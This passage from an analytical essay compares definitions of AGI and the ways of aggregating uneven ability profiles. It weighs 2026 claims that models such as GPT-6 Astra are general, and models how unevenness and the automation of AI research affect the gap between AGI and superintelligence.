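The jaggedness index needs a similar adjustment. The squared index equals the average of the squared z-scores minus the square of their average. For people, the average squared z-score is 1 by definition. The average of N z-scores that all correlate at r has a variance of (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. If nobody's scores need clipping, a person's expected squared index is the difference between the two:

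1 − (1 + (N − 1)r)/N = (1 − r)(N − 1)/N

For ten abilities and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.45, which corresponds to an index of about 0.67. For two abilities at the same correlation, it is 0.25, or an index of 0.5. The same people therefore look more even on two tests than on ten.

The two Gemini models took only two tests, so they should be compared with people who took two tests. With two tests, the index is half the difference between the z-scores. If the tests correlate at 0.5, the full difference has a standard deviation of 1 across people. A difference as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.01 would occur in about one person in 400, and one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's 1.82 in about one in 15. Both figures are rough, because the mathematics scores came from a contest among experts.

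The rules disagree most about a system with one missing ability. Suppose a system is one standard deviation above average on nine abilities but cannot form lasting memories. It recalls none of the 15 words in the earlier example of a memory test, which puts it 4.4 standard deviations below average on that ability. Its average z-score is 0.46, higher than that of about 73% of people, so it comfortably passes a rule based on the average. Its memory score fails every floor in the table, including the one that 99% of people pass. Its jaggedness index is 1.62, or 1.20 after clipping scores at 3 standard deviations from average, and fewer than one person in a thousand would have an index as high as 1.20.

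### What human data can settle

Human data can show how demanding a rule is, and they make some proposed rules hard to defend. Most people would fail a rule that requires every ability to reach the median. A rule that uses only the average can pass a system with a deficit that almost no healthy person has.

They also suggest a compromise, in which an evaluator could require an average at or above the human median and no score more than three standard deviations below average. About half of all people would pass, nearly all of the others would fail only because of their average, and a system with total amnesia would fail. This would be a reasonable standard for a claim that a system has the general intelligence of an ordinary person. However, its floor is very low, since a system that recalled four out of 15 words on the same memory test would pass.

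But the data don't imply that an AGI should resemble an ordinary person. An employer who wants to leave a system in charge of a project for a month needs a floor that depends on the project, regardless of how many people would also fall below it. For someone predicting AI's effect on jobs, the spread may matter more than the average or the floor. Morris and colleagues suspect that very jagged systems will mostly work alongside people, who remain better at some parts of the job. Smoother systems may have little effect until they become cheaper than people, and then replace those people quickly.

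One strong ability can be enough to make an AI system dangerous. A system that finds flaws in power-grid software could do great harm even if its average ability is poor. Morris and colleagues add that complicated attacks usually require several skills, so an evaluator should also track the system's weakest skill among those an attack requires.

The choice of abilities depends on the purpose too. Morris and colleagues distinguish profiles of mental abilities, of practical skills such as programming, and of the tasks for which people actually use a system. A mental profile suits researchers who want to compare machines with minds, but a company choosing a product would learn more from a profile of practical skills. A system could meet the minimum standard in one profile but not in another.

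Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the average together with the stricter measures. That would make disagreements about a verdict easier to understand. If one laboratory calls a system AGI because of its average score and another disagrees because the system scores zero on memory, they may agree on everything the system can do but want an AGI for different purposes.

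## Whether the systems of 2026 count as general

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). The arrival of AGI would once have had consequences under that agreement, but the companies replaced the clause with fixed dates.

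Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. In the same post, he promised another 400,000 of the chips that run AI models. It was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Huang profits from excitement about AI, which is a reason to look for better evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

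Neither statement defined AGI, although both companies have a definition. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* describes Nvidia's as a system that gets top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields. This standard is much easier for a language model to meet than OpenAI's, which is to outperform people at most economically valuable work, because written exams test what language models do best.

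### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, responded by comparing Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no test is generally accepted and that nobody has tried many of the proposed ones on Astra. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation, the paper relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Some other tests require a body, such as the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

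Astra's results on current benchmarks are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at computer use by human standards, because the tests differ in difficulty. Whether Astra improved on its predecessor also depends on the tests used. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's combined index put Astra ahead of 267 other models, while Artificial Analysis's index gave it the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol.

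The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check. An ability profile describes one system, so Astra's profile shouldn't include the discovery.

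### Why one test gave 62.7% and 99.9%

The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores small turn-based games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and let it keep only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up, the provider adapter, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to save space.

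The adapter gives no hints about the games. It lets the model keep its train of thought, as a human player does between moves. In the standard set-up, the model is more like a player who forgets everything after each move except a page of notes. The higher score is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard set-up. The difference between the scores shows how much Astra's performance depends on engineers preserving the right information. Even with its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter.

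Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that similar changes to the set-up tripled Sol's scores. The fair comparison is between their scores in the standard set-up, where Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8% in two months.

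### Breadth despite gaps

The best-known argument that AGI had already arrived appeared as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue that large language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that such a system doesn't have to be perfect, because no human is, and that it doesn't have to master every subject or think like a human.

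Chen and colleagues weigh the evidence in three tiers, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models meet the first two tiers, and that we call people generally intelligent on much weaker evidence.

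Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* records the reactions of other philosophers. Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough table, storing a good answer to every possible question, could pass any written test without being intelligent. How a system produces its answers therefore matters. Chen and colleagues reply that we judge other people by what they do, without looking inside their heads. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* argues that people who see general intelligence in the models' results mistake performance for it.

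A table of stored answers is a poor description of current systems, because they have solved mathematical problems that were still open, and nobody could have stored those answers in advance. But Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. Someone who talks sensibly and passes a difficult exam can almost certainly remember the conversation the next day, because nearly everyone with those abilities can also form new memories. The same inference fails for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. We can credit people with general intelligence on weak evidence because we already know a great deal about people, but we need to test more of a machine's abilities directly.

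Chen and colleagues rely on the finding that individual people have uneven abilities. It refutes any demand for an AI without weaknesses, but gives much less support to the claim that the models' gaps don't matter, because a low score in a healthy adult rarely means that an ability is missing. People with severe amnesia do lack an ability, but they depend on others for help.

Two of their replies to critics are only partly right. They answer the complaint that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. That is true, but it doesn't show that false memories are as common or as easy to spot as models' fabrications. They answer the complaint that models need far more examples than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as a master who took one. That holds for playing chess, but not for a job where the rules change every month,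 because learning quickly is then part of the task.

### Mollick's "almost"

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, takes a more cautious position based on using the models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition, and calls this Jagged AGI. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he acknowledges, most jobs.

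Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny programmable keyboard into a game console. There were no public instructions, so the model studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how its lights, knob and joystick worked. It then wrote six games that ran on the first try. He also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team had produced the plan at the end of an MBA course.

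The model's weaknesses appeared in a different project, a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of the poems that ignored Auden's own views of them. It fixed each problem within minutes after someone pointed it out, but it did not detect any of them on its own.

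In April 2025, Mollick had used the same label for the much weaker models o3 and Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Those models were unreliable enough that users often needed expertise to work out where to trust them. Mollick now thinks the remaining gaps are less about simple errors and more about taste and judgment. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6.2 Astra's high guessing rate, so it may be truer of Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's.

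One expert's chosen projects are good evidence of what a model can do but poor evidence of how often it fails. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it. Mollick also stopped the business before finding out whether the model could run it. Huxiu describes an earlier experiment in which an AI running a San Francisco shop fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

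Mollick's "almost" rests on a task-by-task comparison, so it doesn't depend on any finding about the structure of human abilities. Human data do show that the definition is demanding, since few people, if any, are as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks. A system that just misses this standard may have a wider range of skills than any person and still be unable to do something every colleague could, such as notice that a website is boring.

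### Raising the low points first

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks the weaknesses of current systems rule out AGI for now. In February 2026, he said publicly that these systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone phrased the question a certain way. In his view, a true general intelligence would not be so uneven. He also listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the missing abilities.

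The best argument for this view concerns trust. A person who wins an olympiad medal can do school arithmetic, so an employer doesn't need to check. If a machine can fail at the easier task, its successes at harder ones don't tell us where it is safe to rely on it. Huxiu's figures show the size of the problem. Astra could handle 12-hour tasks on its own if it had to succeed half the time, but only 70-minute tasks if it had to succeed 80% of the time. But people also become less reliable on longer tasks, and without a human figure for comparison we can't tell how much of that drop is peculiar to machines.

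The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the September claims on similar grounds. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and welcomes its use of explicit symbols to represent the rules of a game. But he thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, and he does not accept success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI. He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answers, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also points out that enthusiasts tried the model before its release and sceptics did not.

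Marcus's preferred test comes from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. It has ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing accurate biographies and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is progress on the proof task, but the bet requires a system that can convert any published proof.

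*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped write the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, then turned to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The order is wrong, because the bet on those tasks came almost a year before the definition. But the complaint about difficulty is fair. Three of the tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system has to complete eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of these three, and nearly everyone we call intelligent would fail all of them.

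Hassabis's example seems so strange to people because human mental abilities are positively correlated, a pattern called the positive manifold, and different levels of the same ability are correlated even more strongly. But most people fall below average on something, so human data don't support requiring an even profile. They support a less demanding standard, under which a general system can't lack an ability or fail at things nearly everyone can do. This standard most clearly requires continual learning, but not skill at writing screenplays.

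### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the first ARC-AGI test and co-founded ARC Prize, rejects the approach of scoring a system on a list of abilities. As Krakauer summarises Chollet's view, benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can give a system with enough training data, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills it wasn't prepared for. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

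ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting moves. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although the organisers had expected machines to remain less efficient. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as predicted, and he expects AGI sooner as a result.

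Astra matched people by ARC Prize's own measure, but the organisation does not call it an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its position follows from how the tests work, though it may look like another case of moving the goalposts. A machine that can't solve a puzzle people find easy lacks something that people have, but solving the puzzle shows only that this particular gap has closed. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's results page, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

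A more serious objection is that counting moves ignores what the system learned beforehand. Astra played the games after the largest training run in OpenAI's history, while a person draws on a childhood of play. Chollet's supporters can answer that the games are new to both and require only basic knowledge that everyone has. That makes it unlikely that Astra memorised the answers, but it doesn't make its training equivalent to a person's childhood.

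Chollet's distinction resembles the one psychologists draw between fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge, and human data support it. People who are good at new puzzles are also usually good at other things. AI systems don't reliably show this pattern, even from one set of puzzles to another. In October, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

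Reasoning well about a new problem is also only part of acquiring a skill. A person who learns a game one day plays it better the next. Astra invented a compact notation for the games and used it to plan its moves, but Huxiu reports that it couldn't carry such notation over from one task to the next. H.M. similarly could solve a problem but not remember it later. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't check whether a system still has a skill weeks after learning it and can build on it, which a test of Chollet's definition would have to do.

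### Is "general" the wrong word?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the debate uses the wrong concept. In December 2025, he said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people are good at moving through the physical world and dealing with each other, but poor at chess compared with a computer. They seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve.

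Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that every mind has to specialise to some extent, because no finite system can be best at everything. He considers brains general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute. He also noted that humans invented chess, science and jet aircraft, even though they play chess imperfectly.

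LeCun answered by calculating that all possible brains together can perform only a vanishingly small share of possible yes-or-no visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the nerve can carry 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different signals, or about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. A yes-or-no task gives an answer for each signal, so there are 2 to the power of 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible tasks. LeCun estimates that describing all the connections in a brain takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so possible brains can perform at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ of those tasks.

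The calculation proves that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already accepted. Nearly all the tasks it counts have random answers, like a list of coin tosses too long to store anywhere, and nobody needs to perform them. But Hassabis's appeal to what brains could do in principle is weak too, because an old home computer could also compute anything computable, given unlimited time and memory, and it isn't generally intelligent. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly suggests that intelligent behaviour has to be fast enough for the circumstances.

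LeCun is right that tests of human abilities can't show that people are general in any absolute sense. Psychologists choose tasks that people can do to some extent, so the tests don't measure what share of all possible problems people can solve. But this matters little to whether Astra is an AGI if AGI means matching people. LeCun described the disagreement as largely one of vocabulary, because he objected to calling human-level ability "general". Renaming the goal wouldn't change the comparison with people or its results.

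*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rejects the goal for a different reason. It argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify choosing one aim over another. A system might still match people whether or not AGI was a sensible goal.

### Same evidence, different verdicts

People who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows this by applying different definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. It uses the same evidence for each definition, taken from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

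| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | Everyday claims that AI beats most people | AGI, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Position on a scale | Google DeepMind's levels | Still "Emerging", below "Competent AGI" |
| Profile of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI, mainly because of memory |
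| Efficiency in learning new skills | Chollet | Not AGI, with a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, because no single threshold is possible | Critics of the term | No verdict |

The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stronger than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase too, but they require a system to match such a person across the whole range of abilities, while the claim compares the two only on selected tasks. A system can beat the adult at 50 tasks and still fall short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard because it lacks one of the ten abilities.

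Aguilera Briones invented the claim as a summary of common arguments, and also chose and scored the definitions. Other evaluators might group the definitions differently. But the main result doesn't depend on the scoring, because anyone can check that the definitions have different requirements.

Evidence from 2026 changes only some of the verdicts. The case against AGI under Chollet's definition has lost its main support, since GPT-6 scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. That case now has to rest on whether systems retain skills and can handle less tidy problems. The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues still requires lasting memory, so better reasoning alone can't satisfy it. The economic verdict remains open. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be hiring, as well as a finding that employment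 among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both findings describe what employers have done with AI, which is only indirect evidence of what it can do.

Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived shows that it hasn't, because everyone would recognise the real thing. Aguilera Briones gives a good reason to doubt this. If the definitions measure different things, more capable systems won't necessarily end the dispute. Everyone may eventually agree that a system that passes every test is AGI, but such a system could arrive long after the first one that meets a reasonable definition.

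Aguilera Briones looks for a definition that can settle public disputes, such as whether a contract or a regulation takes effect. He also wants to know who wrote the definition, who certifies the result and who gains from it. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities might prefer a different definition, one that gives early warning at the risk of some false alarms. A forecaster needs a definition tied to something measurable over time and has to use it for every prediction.

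## How unevenness sets the gap between AGI and superintelligence

The same system, improving at the same speed, can take four months or six years to get from AGI to superintelligence, depending on the rules for combining its abilities. A model with only two abilities can show this.

Suppose a system's mathematics is 3 human standard deviations above the human average and gains 2 a year. Its long-term memory is 2 below the average and gains 1 a year. After t years, the levels are:

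mathematics = 3 + 2t

memory = −2 + t

average of the two = 0.5 + 1.5t

Suppose AGI begins at 0, the level of an average person, and superintelligence begins at +4. The system's average ability reached 0 four months ago (t = −0.33) and will reach +4 in 2.33 years. The floor is its weaker ability, memory, which will reach 0 in two years and +4 in six.

| Rule for AGI | Rule for superintelligence | AGI arrives (years from now) | Superintelligence arrives | Gap in years |
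|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | −0.33 | 2.33 | 2.7 |
| Floor | Floor | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | Floor | −0.33 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Floor | Average | 2 | 2.33 | 0.3 |

The combination that gives 6.3 years is probably closest to how people use the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". People who say AGI has arrived usually let a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses, but a superintelligence has to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, which leaves little room for strengths to offset weaknesses.

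If AGI requires a floor on every ability and superintelligence only a high average, a system can become a superintelligence before it becomes an AGI. For example, if mathematics started at +5 instead of +3, the average would reach +4 after 1.67 years, four months before memory reached 0. A forecaster can avoid this by using the same rule for both.

The starting point also matters in real forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects three to six years between "minimal AGI", which can do what most people typically do, and "full AGI", which can also match exceptional human achievements.

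### Superhuman on arrival

When memory reaches the human average after two years, mathematics is already at +7. Gaps like this are the basis of a popular argument that superintelligence will soon follow AGI. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, argues that a machine at least as good as a human at every skill will in practice be "much better than a human on many of those skills", so the first human-level AI may look very superhuman.

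Ray Kurzweil had made a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected machines that acquired the strengths of human intelligence, such as recognising subtle patterns, to combine them with their existing ability to recall billions of facts exactly, repeat a skill without tiring and share knowledge very quickly. More recently, the philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to match a normal human. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) endorse her warning that people who wait for an AI just like us may be caught off guard by superintelligence.

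The argument is right about what such a system would look like, and AI Impacts sensibly concludes from it that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. But it doesn't follow that superintelligence must come soon after one does. If the weakest ability determines both dates, the gap in years is 4 divided by that ability's yearly gain. The gap is one year if the ability gains 4 a year, four years if it gains 1, and eight years if it gains 0.5. These figures are the same whether mathematics is at +7 or +70.

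The last ability to reach the human level may not be the last to become superhuman. A third ability, perhaps literary taste, might start at +1 and gain only 0.25 a year. It would not delay AGI, but it would be at +1.5 when AGI arrives and would need another ten years to reach +4.

Game-playing programs have moved through the range of human ability at very different speeds. According to *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs covered a similar range in about twenty years, but went from never having beaten a professional to dominating the world champion in only six months. If even one of an AI system's weak abilities improved as slowly as chess programs did, the gap between AGI and superintelligence could last for decades.

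Language models have sometimes improved much faster. Between the two Gemini models that Morris and colleagues (2026) compared, visual reasoning was the weaker ability but was catching up. It rose by 1.49 standard deviations, while mathematics rose by only 0.30, although mathematics scores were close to the test's maximum. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that memory storage stayed at zero in the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so forecasters have no trend to extend for that ability.

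Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a superintelligence better than people at virtually everything will ever arrive. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems have different designs. But different designs are only a reason to expect different strengths, and they don't stop a machine from overtaking people at what people do best. Chess programs, for example, once calculated well but judged positions poorly, and now they do both better than people.

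### Shared and specific gains

The gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on whether progress raises all abilities together or only some of them. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from one to the other: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and AI systems that improve themselves. These routes could affect an ability profile very differently. A larger model may be better at almost everything, while a new paradigm might supply one missing ability. Coordination helps most when the agents have different weaknesses.

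A simple way to include this in the model is to split each ability's yearly gain into a shared part and a specific part:

gain of ability i = c + dᵢ

Here c is the same for every ability and dᵢ is specific to ability i. In the original example, c could be 1, with a specific gain of 1 for mathematics and 0 for memory. Raising c to 2 would cut the gap between the two floors from four years to two, but raising the specific gain for mathematics would not change it.

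The two abilities together gain 3 standard deviations a year. The next table varies only how that total is divided between them, using the floor for both AGI and superintelligence.

| Where the yearly gain of 3 goes | AGI arrives after | Superintelligence arrives after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to mathematics, 1 to memory | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 to each | 1.3 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |
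| All to memory until it reaches +4, then all to mathematics | 0.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| All to mathematics | Never | Never | None |

If developers can choose where the gains go, strong abilities do shorten the gap. An even system with both abilities at 0 needs a total of 8 standard deviations of improvement, which takes 2.7 years at 3 a year. A system with mathematics at +3 and memory at 0 needs only 5, which takes 1.7 years. If mathematics is at +4 or above, only memory has to improve, and the gap is 1.3 years. This is the best version of the argument that AGI will be superhuman on arrival, because it explains how strong abilities help, which is by freeing effort for the remaining weaknesses.

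However, effort doesn't always transfer so easily. Money spent on mathematics problems can fund work on memory instead, but nobody may know what work is needed. A strong general factor across AI models can't show that the next improvement will reach an ability that every model lacks. Correlations between people's abilities are even weaker evidence of how engineers' work on one ability will affect an AI system's other abilities.

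### Removing a deficit at once

A breakthrough could also raise a weak ability suddenly. Suppose one comes after a year, when mathematics is at +5 and memory is at −1. If it raises memory to exactly 0, AGI arrives that day, but superintelligence is still four years away. If it raises memory to +1, the gap is three years, and if it raises memory to +4, there is no gap. A breakthrough therefore shortens the gap only to the extent that it raises the weak ability above the human level.

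The deficit that people most often expect to disappear in this way is the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, compared teaching a current model to a saxophone class in which nobody would learn to play, because the teacher sends each student away after one attempt and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. But if a model could learn on the job, its copies could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, which no person can do. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even without better algorithms.

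*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives another reason to expect a jump. It argues that AI systems already have two superhuman kinds of memory, the knowledge they gain in training and a context that holds hundreds of pages, but no way to move information from one to the other. If only that connection is missing, adding it could take AI memory from far below human level to far above it.

In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough calculation that supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon. One such run would use as much computation as more than 3,000 human lifetimes. A machine that learned as much as a person from each experience, using a similar amount of computation, would therefore be vastly superhuman almost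 at once. Greenblatt concludes that early systems will probably learn less from each experience than people do, or need much more computation to learn as much, and either would slow the jump to superintelligence.

Patel expected a slower process too. Companies release new features as soon as they can, so users would probably see a broken early version of continual learning first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel estimated that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Pooling experience should also have diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants will learn many more new things than the next thousand. In August 2026, Patel still treated the problem as unsolved in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

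Experts disagree about how hard it is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's view that it is a major bottleneck, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* says it may be harder than researchers expect, which would leave AI superhuman in some areas but unable to do many ordinary tasks.

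Machine learning ability seems more likely to improve gradually than in a single jump, because people learn at many different speeds and machines presumably can too. On Garlick's theory of human intelligence, people who learn more easily end up better at many things. Likewise, a machine that learned well from experience would improve faster at everything it practised. So even a gradual improvement in learning would raise c, the shared gain, as well as the floor.

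### Bottlenecks in AI research

The model so far uses constant gains, but AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. Research involves different kinds of tasks, so an uneven system speeds up some parts much more than others.

Imagine a research project that takes 100 days. If AI makes 80 days of the work instantaneous, the other 20 days remain, so the project is five times as fast. More generally, if a share s of the work becomes instantaneous, the speed-up is at most

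1 / (1 − s)

The limit on the speed-up is 2 when s is 50%, 10 when s is 90% and 100 when s is 99%. If AI does the 80 days of work ten times faster rather than instantly, the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is 3.6. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

A superhuman ability therefore helps only if it applies to a task that takes up a lot of the time. Morris and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that implementing ideas in code is a major bottleneck in AI research. If so, a system that programs brilliantly could speed up research even if it had few original ideas. They add that a system exceptionally good at scheduling experiments and making programs efficient could get more research out of the same chips.

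Under the formula, the gap can be very short if the system's weakest ability is also what holds back research. Suppose a system without lasting memory can automate half of AI research, and one with human-level memory can automate 90%. Research then runs at most twice as fast before AGI and ten times as fast afterwards. At those speeds, the two years of progress before AGI take one year, and the four years of progress after it take 0.4 years, about five months. But if waiting for training runs to finish still takes up half of all research time, the speed-up stays at 2 and the gap is two years.

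Cost also matters. AI Impacts distinguishes a system that matches people at any price from one that does so at the same cost as human labour. Only the cheaper one could replace research staff in large numbers. An AGI that cost a thousand times as much as a researcher would do little to speed up research until its price fell.

### When substitution weakens the limit

Amdahl's law assumes that the project still needs the remaining 20 days of work. Researchers can sometimes avoid that work by doing more of the work that AI has made fast. If an AI is poor at judging which of a hundred experiments is most promising, but can write and analyse all of them instantly, it may be able to run a small version of each instead of choosing one.

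Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a weighted version of the generalised mean, the formula that Fourati uses to combine ability scores:

research output = (s × Aᵖ + (1 − s) × Bᵖ)^(1/p)

Here A is the amount of automated work, B is the amount of everything else, and both start at 1. When p is negative, Aᵖ shrinks towards zero as A grows, so output can't exceed (1 − s)^(1/p). A p of −1 gives Amdahl's limit of 1 / (1 − s). The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, is 1 / (1 − p). The next table gives the limits when s is 80%.

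| p | Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (the lower of A and B) | 0 | None |
| −4 | 0.2 | 1.5 times |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.5 | 5 times |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 625 times |
| 0 (geometric mean) or higher | 1 or higher | No limit |

Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal, but the evidence on its value is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between computing power and research labour, using data from four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. When its economic model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, the estimate is about zero, which would mean that any amount of extra AI labour achieves little without more chips. But the paper finds that the estimate depends heavily on which version of the economic model it uses, and four firms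 are too few to show which version is right.

The limit can also rise over time, because AI may learn to do more of the remaining work. If 20% of research still needs people and that share halves every year, it will fall to 2.5% after three years, and Amdahl's limit will rise from 5 to 40. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough.

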